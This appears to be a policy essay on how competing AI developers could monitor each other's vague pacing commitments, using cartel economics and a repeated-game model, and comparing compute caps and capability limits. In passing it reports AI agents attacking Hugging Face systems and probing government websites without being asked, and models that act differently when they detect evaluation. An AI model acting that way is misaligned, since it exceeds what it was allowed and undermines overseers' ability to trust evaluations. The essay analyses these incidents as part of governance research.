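# Monitoring Compliance with Judgement-Based Pacing Commitments among Competing AI Developers

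## Pacing commitments and the judgements inside them

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

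Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer that slows down alone can therefore lose its position quickly, so it has good reason to want proof that its rivals are slowing down too. It has equally good reason to interpret its own promises loosely.

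Between September and December 2026, the leading developers promised to slow or restrain parts of their work. Few of those promises can be reduced to a number. Most depend on words such as "adequate" or "satisfied", which the company that made the promise usually interprets itself.

### What the companies promised

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Amodei said this was starting to happen across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During a test, a swarm of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve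 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet.

He explained that pacing requires companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but does not require companies to halt model training. (To align a model is to make it behave in line with human values and intentions.) The definition therefore contains a judgement, because it does not specify how much time is adequate.

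Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent reviewers with nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, without waiting for others to do the same. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Neither Anthropic's pledge nor OpenAI's specified a rate of AI progress.

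On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The signatories, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Accord is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits". Each company undertakes to:

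- run "robust internal controls" on the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that those controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing; and
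- designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

None of the four layers concerns speed. The Accord is a promise about controls, and it bears on pacing mainly because it brings outside reviewers into all six companies. Its wording also leaves much open. Controls must be "robust" and must work "as intended", which means as the company itself intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, although they did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's client briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes the approach as corporate self-policing. When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding in any way, he replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams'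 *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", outlined principles for legislation, and described the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily, two of which bear directly on pace. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it has delayed the pretraining (the initial training stage) of its next model by at least six weeks.

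### Rules, standards and judgement

Lawyers have long argued about whether to write requirements as numbers or as qualities. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow explains the difference as one of when the content of the law is decided. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour settles what the law requires before anyone gets into a car, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a particular driver was going too fast for the road.

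A bright-line rule is a requirement for which anyone can identify a breach from a fact or number, such as a fixed count of days. A qualitative standard requires some quality, such as safety or adequacy, and someone has to apply it to the facts after the event. A judgement-based commitment is a promise whose fulfilment depends on an evaluation about which informed people can disagree. A promise that contains a number is still judgement-based if someone has to make such an evaluation before the number applies.

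Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, because the drafter has to settle the right answer in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because the people bound by them have to guess what they require and a court has to decide each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and uniform, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. On that reasoning, a standard seems sensible for frontier AI, because large training runs are few, each differs from the last, and nobody can list today the safeguards that next year's model will need.

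Kaplow's standards, however, rely on an adjudicator to supply the missing content once the facts are known. The promises of autumn 2026 have no adjudicator, so the company writes the standard, acts under it and then decides whether it has met it. A legislature and a court could reasonably divide the work of writing a standard and judging compliance, but the arrangement is much weaker when one party does both.

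People tend to group three different activities under "oversight". Monitoring is gathering evidence on whether a company is keeping a commitment. Verification is establishing the answer in a form that will convince an outside judge. A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to such a judge, and merely observable if the parties can see it but cannot prove it. Enforcement is attaching a consequence to an adverse finding, which is a reviewer's conclusion that a company has broken or is not meeting a commitment.

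The Accord shows why it matters to separate monitoring, verification and enforcement. It provides plenty of monitoring, by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It provides little verification, because each company's auditor may use a different method and reach a conclusion that nobody can compare with the others. Its only enforcement is the moral force that Trump claimed for it. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for the "verifiability" of any pacing commitment, but whether they can provide it depends on what they have to verify.

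### The 14-day waiting period

Anthropic's waiting period looks like the easiest of the autumn's promises to check, because it has a fixed length. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait two weeks before using that model in research "aimed at" making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei describes the arrangement as an experiment.

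The length of the wait is a bright line, since anyone with the two dates can count the days between the start of the clock and the start of capabilities research. But someone has to decide which event starts the clock. Developers train a model in stages and save usable versions along the way. If the clock starts only when the last stage ends, researchers could use an earlier version for weeks before the waiting period begins. If it starts after pretraining, much of the two weeks may pass before the model is useful to them. Anthropic could settle this by naming the event in advance, and its training logs would then show the date.

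Whether a model advances the frontier of capabilities is harder to judge. The frontier could mean Anthropic's own best model or the best model anywhere, and Anthropic cannot see what its rivals have trained but not released. A model can also be better than its predecessor at programming but no better at biology, so somebody has to choose the tests and decide how large an improvement counts. If a company releases many small updates, none may trigger the wait on its own, even though together they amount to a new generation. Internal test results are the natural record and would show how the model scored, but Anthropic would still decide whether that score falls short of an advance.

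The words "aimed at" make the restriction depend on purpose. Access logs can show which employee used the model, when, and for what immediate task, such as rewriting a piece of code, but not why the employee wanted the code. A reviewer would need project plans, internal messages and interviews with staff to find that out, and would still be relying largely on how people describe their own work.

The exemption adds to the difficulty because safety research and capabilities research overlap. In his September essay, for example, Amodei argued that slowing down is worthwhile now because current models offer "insight into both how to build AI well and what can sometimes go wrong". If so, much of what safety researchers learn during the fortnight will also help the people who build the next model.

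In a hypothetical case, an engineer on an alignment team asks the new model, on the fifth day of a waiting period, to speed up the software that runs the team's experiments. The request is honest, and the team needs the result that week. The engineers preparing the next model use the same software, so their experiments also run faster from the next morning. The log shows one session, by a safety employee, on a safety project. Two reviewers reading this log could disagree about whether Anthropic had kept its promise. One might conclude that it had, since the work was aimed at safety, while the other might conclude that the new model had improved its successor on day five, which the waiting period exists to prevent.

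Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint in software terms. The blogger uses AI coding agents under written instructions, and reports that one agent ignored an instruction in capital letters. The blogger concludes that a written rule is only a request, and that control comes from code that blocks the forbidden act. On this view, the 14-day wait is a written rule for a whole company, and the company itself decides what the exemption covers.

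The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose staff can be questioned and dismissed, but it does suggest a remedy. Anthropic could bar its capabilities teams from using the new model for any purpose for 14 days. A reviewer would then need only the access list and the logs, and wouldn't have to judge why someone used the model. However, a ban by team would stop some harmless work, and the engineer in the example could still use the model because he or she belongs to an alignment team.

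### "Satisfied" and "confident"

The six-week delay also appears to be a matter of dates, and Anthropic is the only source for both of them. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

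Anthropic's S-1, the document that an American company files with the regulator before it sells shares to the public, is decent independent evidence that a delay took place. Tech Trenches notes that in the filing, dated 26 October, the company told investors it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Because false statements in an S-1 carry legal risk, even this critic accepts that some postponement occurred. The filing does not establish how long the delay lasted, and it cannot show whether Anthropic used the time well.

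The objection about outsiders may also be too strong. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who could ask to see something like a planning calendar. How much they do see is in dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but argues that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

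A calendar cannot settle whether Anthropic keeps the next part of its commitment, which is to extend the delay in January if it is not "satisfied" with its progress on safety. Anthropic "decides what satisfied means", as Tech Trenches puts it. If training begins on schedule, outsiders would see the same thing whether Anthropic had reviewed the work thoroughly and found it good or had looked at what its competitors were doing and lowered its expectations. The company would break the promise only by starting training while dissatisfied, and it could always avoid that by lowering its expectations until it was satisfied.

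OpenAI made a promise of the same type two months earlier. The Associated Press reported that in late September the company paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The pause also covered evaluation and the use of tools "(defined broadly)" by "our most capable models", so both what it covers and when it ends are open to interpretation. Because the reported condition for resuming is OpenAI's own confidence, outsiders who see it restart training can infer little more than that it says it is confident.

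The two promises differ in what happens if nobody decides anything. Anthropic's delay has a minimum length and is due to end in January, so training goes ahead then unless someone inside the company concludes that progress has been too slow. OpenAI's pause continues until someone concludes that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's version is more cautious because doubt alone is enough to prolong the pause. However, Anthropic's minimum is a figure that an evaluator could check, and OpenAI's reported condition contains no equivalent.

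Both companies could make their promises more testable without turning them into bright-line rules. Before the decision, each could write down what it would need to see to be satisfied or confident, and give the document to someone outside the company. A reviewer could then compare the evidence with those criteria. People would still disagree about whether the safeguards met the criteria, but the company could no longer settle the question by saying it was satisfied or confident.

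The largest promise in the November essay, which Amodei made in brackets, has the same weakness. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice that it was wrong, or why it would then stop. Outsiders cannot monitor a belief, so at most they could collect the evidence that ought to change it, and Amodei did not say what that evidence would be.

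## Why compliance with a qualitative promise is hard to establish

Even if a company wrote down in advance what would satisfy it, its rivals would have trouble checking whether it had met those criteria. The difficulty has several unrelated causes. Giving reviewers more access, for example, helps with missing evidence but does little to resolve disagreements between reviewers.

### The company holds the evidence

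The company under review holds almost all the relevant evidence, from training logs and internal test results to the minutes of the meeting where managers decided they were satisfied. Its rivals have the strongest interest in whether it kept its promise, but they see little beyond the products it releases.

Economists know this problem from cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing such an agreement as a problem of information, because a member that can break it secretly earns more than one that keeps to it. Members of some cartels inspected one another's accounts, but Stigler thought that even this gave "only limited assurance", and that nothing could ultimately replace getting the prices from the buyers. Pacing commitments have no close equivalent of the buyer. A data-centre operator may know how much computing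 power a developer used, but no customer receives the "adequate safeguards" a developer promised and can report on them.

Stigler also calculated that if a rival has a probability p of hearing about any one secret price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of n cuts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 cuts and almost 100% for 1,000. Cheating is therefore safest when it takes few acts. A developer may need only one meeting to loosen what it counts as "adequate", whereas secretly training a large model during a pause would require many employees to keep quiet for weeks.

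Full access would not always solve the problem either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight depends on an overseer who can evaluate the system, and that frontier AI weakens this condition. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and access to their weights and training logs does not fix that. The company itself may therefore not know whether its safeguards work, in which case a reviewer who reads all its documents will not know either.

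### Observable but not verifiable

A reviewer who reaches a firm view may still be unable to prove it to anyone else. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) with the distinction between observable and verifiable information. It became a standard assumption of incomplete-contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements that cannot cover every situation. In a typical case, a buyer and a supplier both know that a part is badly made, but it meets every written specification and the buyer cannot show a court what is wrong with it. Adding "good quality" to the contract would not help, because the court could not tell whether the part met that standard.

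After a month inside an AI company, an outside evaluator and a member of the safety team could easily both be convinced that managers had rushed the safety work. Their reasons might include the tone of meetings, the questions nobody asked, and their experience of similar projects. A rival deciding whether to resume its own training could do little with those reasons, and confidentiality might keep it from seeing the rest of the evidence.

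Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, criticised the theory because most work in the field does not derive its simple contracts from first principles. It justifies them by practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of foreseeing events and the expense of going to court. This gap matters because a contract might induce two parties who know the same fact to reveal it, for instance by asking each for a separate report and penalising both if the reports differed. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, had responded to earlier work by the same critics with a model that they said provided the missing foundation.

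This dispute probably matters less for pacing than for ordinary contracts. Separate reports help only when two parties know the same thing, and rival developers do not see each other's safety work. Whether that work is "adequate" isn't quite a matter of fact either, since two people could read every document about it and still disagree.

### Honest reviewers can differ

In his own study, for example, Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, on six dimensions such as accountability. He used a four-point scale ("strong", "adequate", "strained" and "failing") and set out the questions and indicators behind each rating. Even so, he says that another analyst could reasonably reach different conclusions in borderline cases, particularly between "adequate" and "strained". He was the only rater, so the study cannot show how often that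 would happen.

Disagreement creates a further problem when the person judging has something to gain. An employer who promises a bonus for good work, and alone decides whether the work was good, saves money by judging harshly. MacLeod (2003) studied such contracts in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*. As Lang (2023) quotes him, they cannot draw out honest opinions if they are "budget-balancing", meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. One solution is for the employer to pay the same total whatever the verdict, with part going to a third party when the verdict is bad. The employer then has no reason to lie, and the worker still has a reason to work. However, a bad verdict leaves the employer and worker together worse off.

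In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) examined arrangements that rest on the value of a continuing relationship. He found that when performance measures are subjective, the best contract ends the relationship after poor performance. Ending it hurts both sides, so it serves the same purpose as paying a third party. MacLeod's best contract relies on bonuses rather than the threat of dismissal. Levin's seems closer to the situation of competing developers, who have no employer to pay them bonuses and whose main sanction is to stop cooperating.

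If an adverse finding against Anthropic allowed OpenAI to speed up development while Anthropic paused, nobody should put much weight on OpenAI's opinion of Anthropic's safeguards. That opinion is credible only if OpenAI does not benefit from it, so both companies must lose something when the finding is adverse, even if it is mistaken.

### Restraint or bad luck

Rivals can also try to infer compliance from results, but results depend partly on chance. A developer that releases nothing impressive for a quarter may be holding back, or its training run may have failed. A developer that suddenly pulls ahead may have cheated, or it may have found a better method while keeping its promises. Clarke (1983) makes the same point about cartels, where apparent cheating may be just an unusual observation.

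More observations would help distinguish a broken promise from chance. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) gives the example of a player who should lose about 15 out of 50 rounds of a dice game but loses 20. The player wonders whether the die is unfair, and becomes surer after losing 40 out of 100 or 400 out of 1,000. If the chance of losing each round were really 30%, the player would lose at least 20 out of 50 about 8% of the time, at least 40 out of 100 about 2% of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 almost never.

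Frontier AI offers far fewer rounds than that. A reviewer who judged a company once a quarter would need twelve and a half years to collect 50 observations, and the technology would have changed greatly by then. Stigler expected collusion to be weak in the construction industry for a related reason. Each building is nearly unique, so rivals cannot tell whether the winning bidder cut its price unless everyone bids openly to the same specification. A large training run is also nearly unique, and written criteria are the closest thing it could have to a specification.

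### Companies interpret their own terms

Even with full evidence, a company could still interpret a vague promise in its own favour. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that cited "intense competitive pressure" and called for an international framework to slow AI development. Managers face the same pressure when they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. Even honest people will tend to think well of safeguards they have worked on for months, especially if a competitor is about to release a better model.

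Stigler expected a firm that undercut an agreed price to deny it or, if nobody would believe that, to blame a disobedient subordinate. He also expected it to often disguise the cut as a change in some other term of the sale. A developer that decides for itself what "adequate" means can choose a lenient meaning, so it needs no such excuse or disguise. Its rivals may then adopt the same meaning, and the agreement could steadily weaken without anyone having clearly broken it.

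### How rivals can cooperate without seeing clearly

Rivals can still keep an agreement without a court if each expects to lose future cooperation by cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how this can happen when nobody can see who is cheating. In the model, each company decides how much to produce without seeing what the others produce. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. When the price falls, a company may have produced too much, or customers may have bought less.

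The companies deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. Each restricts its output as long as the price stays above the trigger. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then restrict output again. Overproducing would earn a company extra profit but raise the risk of a price war. The agreement holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the extra profit.

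When the agreement works, no company cheats. Every price war is therefore the result of weak demand, and every company knows this. They still have to go through with the price war, because if they forgave a low price whenever they believed no one had cheated, overproducing would no longer carry any risk and companies would soon start doing it.

Green and Porter thought that the American railway freight industry of the 1880s fitted their model well. In an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, there is a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, or about one war a year. Price wars can happen this often even when every firm is keeping to the agreement.

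They also called their assumptions "quite restrictive". The industry must be stable, companies must be able to change only their output, and each must have an accurate idea of the others' costs. Frontier AI hardly fits that description, so the model is a better guide to incentives than to what will happen. But its requirement that all the companies see the same signal still applies, because otherwise they will not agree on when cooperation has broken down. A confidential report to one company's board does not give them that shared signal.

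### A two-company example

A simpler version shows how good the reviewers have to be. Two developers have promised to pace their work, and each quarter each one either complies or secretly races. If both comply, each receives a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. In any single quarter, a developer gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both comply than if they both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compared the AI industry.

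At the end of each quarter, a reviewer publishes a verdict. The false-alarm rate, a, is the chance of an adverse finding when both companies have complied. The detection rate, b, is the chance of an adverse finding when either has not. After any adverse finding, both companies race from then on. The discount factor, d, is what a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth to a company today, so a patient company has a d close to 1.

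Cheating brings an immediate gain, g, of 5 − 3 = 2. The collapse of the agreement costs each company L = 3 − 1 = 2 in every later quarter. Let S be the value of a working agreement compared with racing for ever. It consists of L this quarter plus the discounted value of the agreement next quarter, if it survives:

S = L + d(1 − a)S, which gives S = L / [1 − d(1 − a)].

A company that cheats raises the chance of collapse from a to b. It will comply if the gain is no larger than the expected loss, which means that g ≤ d(b − a)S. Substituting for S gives the condition

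d ≥ g / [g(1 − a) + L(b − a)].

The results for g = L = 2 depend heavily on the quality of the reviewing:

| Reviewing | False-alarm rate (a) | Detection rate (b) | Smallest d at which both comply | Average time before a false alarm ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Never |
| Fairly good | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 10 quarters |
| Poor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 quarters |

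With poor reviewing, cooperation fails, because no company values the distant future as highly as the present. The reviewers in that row are twice as likely to raise the alarm when someone has cheated as when no one has, which is better than guesswork but not enough. The formula gives a d below 1 only if b/a is greater than 1 + g/L, which is 2 here. Generous self-interpretation makes cooperation harder still by lowering b. If a company can argue its way out of enough adverse findings to bring b down from 0.6 to 0.3, while a stays at 0.1, the required d rises from 0.71 to 0.91.

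### Patience and a decisive prize

By financial standards, 0.71 is not a demanding threshold. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a payoff three months away is worth about 0.98 of the same payoff today, so a company with normal business horizons should comply under fairly good reviewing, as long as it expects the contest to continue.

That expectation may be wrong in AI. If recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow by itself, one company might get so far ahead that the others could never catch up, and they would have no later quarters in which to punish it. The chance of this happening reduces d. In the example, if the companies estimate that chance at more than about 27% a quarter, d falls below 0.71 and the agreement fails.

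A decisive prize can also raise g. American developers are so close together that an undetected quarter of racing could be worth a company's whole lead. If the payoff from cheating were 13 instead of 5, g would be 10, and fairly good reviewing would no longer support any cooperation.

Companies can respond by promising less. Stigler reasoned that a cartel with weak enforcement must keep its prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting them. A mild slowdown might give each company 2 when both comply and 2.5 when it cheats, which makes g 0.5 and L 1. If d is 0.8, even the poor reviewers in the table could then sustain an agreement. This works only if the gain from cheating shrinks faster than the benefit of cooperating, which is plausible for a small slowdown but not certain.

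### What the example leaves out

The companies may not need to end the agreement permanently to deter cheating. The price wars in Green and Porter's model are temporary, and a temporary punishment can work here too. If d is 0.9 and reviewing is fairly good, four quarters of racing after each adverse finding are enough. This raises S, the value of the agreement to each company, from about 10.5 to about 15, compared with 20 under perfect monitoring. But if permanent collapse would not deter cheating, a shorter punishment would not either, because it is a weaker deterrent.

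Sanctions could also target one company, because a reviewer of an AI developer would know whose safeguards were inadequate. The companies in Green and Porter's model cannot identify a violator. AI companies might still not apply milder or more targeted sanctions in practice. In theory, they do not need an elaborate scale of sanctions. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that some of the best symmetric arrangements in Green and Porter's model use only two levels of output.

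The example also assumes that the companies receive only one verdict each quarter. They could instead agree to act only if two independent reviewers both reached an adverse finding in the same quarter. For the poor reviewers, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 25% to about 6% and the detection rate from 50% to 25%. The required d falls from 1 to 0.89, so cooperation becomes possible. For the fairly good reviewers, the required d rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.75, but a false alarm ends the agreement once in 100 quarters on average instead of once in 10. These gains depend on the reviewers making separate mistakes, and two reviewers who read the same file, prepared by the same company, will often make the same ones.

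Cooperation is harder with more developers. Suppose five developers each have their own reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, and an adverse finding against any of them ends the agreement. Even if all five comply, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 41%. If one of them cheats, the chance of an adverse finding rises to 74%. This is less than double, so with the same payoffs the agreement fails.

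Finally, the example assumes the judgement-based commitment is the only one in force. A bright-line rule that survived the collapse would make the collapse less harmful. If the rule raised the payoff from racing from 1 to 2, L would fall to 1 and the fairly good reviewers would need a d of 0.87. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found a similar effect in employment in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. If objective measures are nearly perfect, informal promises based on subjective ones cannot be sustained, because a firm loses too little by breaking them. They also found that the two types of measure can reinforce each other. A hard limit might reinforce a pacing commitment if it reduced what a company could gain by cheating.

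### How often an adverse finding is right

When reviewers report an adverse finding, rivals will want to know how likely it is to be true. This depends on how common breaches are and how good the reviewers are. Suppose a breach occurs in 10% of quarters, whether through deliberate cheating or carelessness, and the reviewers are fairly good. Out of 100 quarters, ten contain a breach, and the reviewers catch six of them. They also raise a false alarm in nine of the other 90. Only six of the 15 adverse findings, or 40%, are correct.

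Most adverse findings are against companies that complied, so a company that has just received one can accurately say that it is probably innocent. A guilty company would say the same, and its rivals cannot tell from the figures whether it cheated. If they give it the benefit of the doubt every time, they remove the penalty that deterred cheating, but if they act on every finding, they will punish compliant companies more often than guilty ones.

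The less often companies breach their commitments, the less likely an adverse finding is to be correct. If breaches occur in only 2% of quarters, about 11% of adverse findings are correct. In Green and Porter's model, nobody cheats, so every adverse finding is wrong. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree helps considerably. If breaches occur in 10% of quarters and both reviewers find one, there is an 80% chance that they are right. But they would both find a breach in only 36% of the quarters that contained one.

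Favourable verdicts can also be wrong. In the same 100 quarters, the reviewers issue 85 favourable verdicts and miss a breach in four of them. A favourable verdict therefore lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to just under 5%, which may not reassure a company that could lose its lead in a single quarter.

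## The case for measurable limits instead of judgement

In the two-company example, much of the trouble came from reviewers who were sometimes wrong. Supporters of measurable limits want to rely on reviewers as little as possible. They argue that a company should risk its lead on a rival's promise only if the promise limits something measurable, such as days, chips or a test score. People would still need judgement to set the limit, but only once, in advance. After that, whether a company had breached it would be a matter of fact.

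The formula from that example shows how much a measurable limit could help. Suppose an inspector checking a bright-line rule raises a false alarm in 1% of quarters and catches 80% of breaches. Both companies then comply if their discount factor is at least 0.56, compared with 0.71 under fairly good reviewing. A false alarm ends the agreement after 100 quarters on average, instead of 10. However, this assumes that a company cannot race without breaking the rule. If it can, the inspector is no more likely to raise the alarm when it races than when it complies, and the agreement fails however patient the companies are.

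Governments have used published limits for sensitive technology before. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that American export-control rules have for decades stated thresholds for properties such as encryption bit length or computer hardware performance. Companies could work out their obligations from those figures while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants an equivalent for AI.

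### Waiting periods

The simplest candidate for a measurable limit is a waiting period fixed by law. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that, for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same idea.

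A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If a company needs 180 days to build each model, and cannot start without help from the previous one, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to 270 days. If AI cuts the build time to 30 days, the same wait quadruples the cycle, to 120 days. Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

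Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calculates that if Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its models, a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. Both totals are generous because he assumes no progress during the waits, whereas researchers could carry on working with the previous model.

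An inspector would need the training dates and access logs, as with the 14-day wait. A developer could identify the model by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights that does not reveal them. The inspector could then compare fingerprints, dates and team names without learning how the model works.

A company could comply with the wait and still defeat its purpose. It could use the new model to train a slightly weaker one that falls outside the rule, and give the weaker model to its researchers immediately. It could also develop three lines of models, staggered so that one model finishes training each month. Each model would wait 90 days, but researchers would still receive a new one every month.

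### Caps on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators could cap it for any one model, and an inspector wouldn't need to see any code to estimate the maximum a data centre could have supplied. If a data centre has 10,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it needs about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A company with only two weeks of unexplained chip time there could not have used that much compute to train a model at the site.

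OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) raised the possibility of limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. It also suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make international inspection workable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check whether hostile states were keeping to such a limit. They would first locate the chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. They could instead locate new chips by timing the chips' responses to servers around the world, although someone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its responses. Inspectors would then rule out the sites that could not support a large training run.

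At the remaining sites, operators would keep a register of what their chips had done. Inspectors would re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, and the operator would try to show that too few chip-hours remained outside the declared work for a violation. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but no access to code.

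Scher and Thiergart thought that verifying many international agreements was probably feasible with enough political will, but that most of the methods needed years of research first. They assumed that a well-resourced state would try to cheat. American companies under American inspectors would probably be easier to check, because they would find it harder to hide a supply of chips. But Scher and Thiergart also warned that a large training run could be spread across sites with around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might still have to watch fairly small data centres.

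A bigger weakness is that a company can stay under the cap and still race by finding training methods that need less compute. Small experiments are often enough to find them. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six-week delay, and that Amodei expected this to make up for part of the lost time. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years.

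A company can also improve a system after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding, and that their abilities increasingly depend on this scaffolding and on the computing power used to run them. They warn that rules based on training compute may quickly become outdated and may be hard for a regulator to revise.

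Anthropic seems to agree. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's proposed regulatory framework uses 10^25 FLOP, along with revenue or research spending, to decide which developers the rules cover. The compute threshold is not a cap. Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on measures of capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

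Scher and Thiergart chose compute as a proxy, but wrote that an agreement might ideally restrict dangerous development on the basis of an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. They considered the field's understanding of safety too undeveloped to discuss that goal properly. To check that a company deploys a model in line with its safety case, inspectors would need to know about and monitor every running copy of the model. They suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. This is far more intrusive than counting chips, and somebody would still have to judge whether the safety case was sound.

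### Capability thresholds

Amodei also prefers to limit capability directly. UA.News reports that he considered legislation that would either limit the computing power companies devote to expanding capabilities or ban training or deploying models above a certain level of capability without appropriate safeguards. He favours the ban, with an agency setting the thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for automated AI research, if pacing proves necessary. The government would specify when such research is likely to pose severe risks, and companies that passed the threshold would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

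A company can't avoid a capability limit by finding a more efficient training method, as it could with a compute cap. Inspectors would measure the model's performance on a set of tests. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the inspector tests the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making sure the test is effective. Trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved, can help with the first two. They do little to make the test effective, so an authentic score can still be a poor guide to what the model can do.

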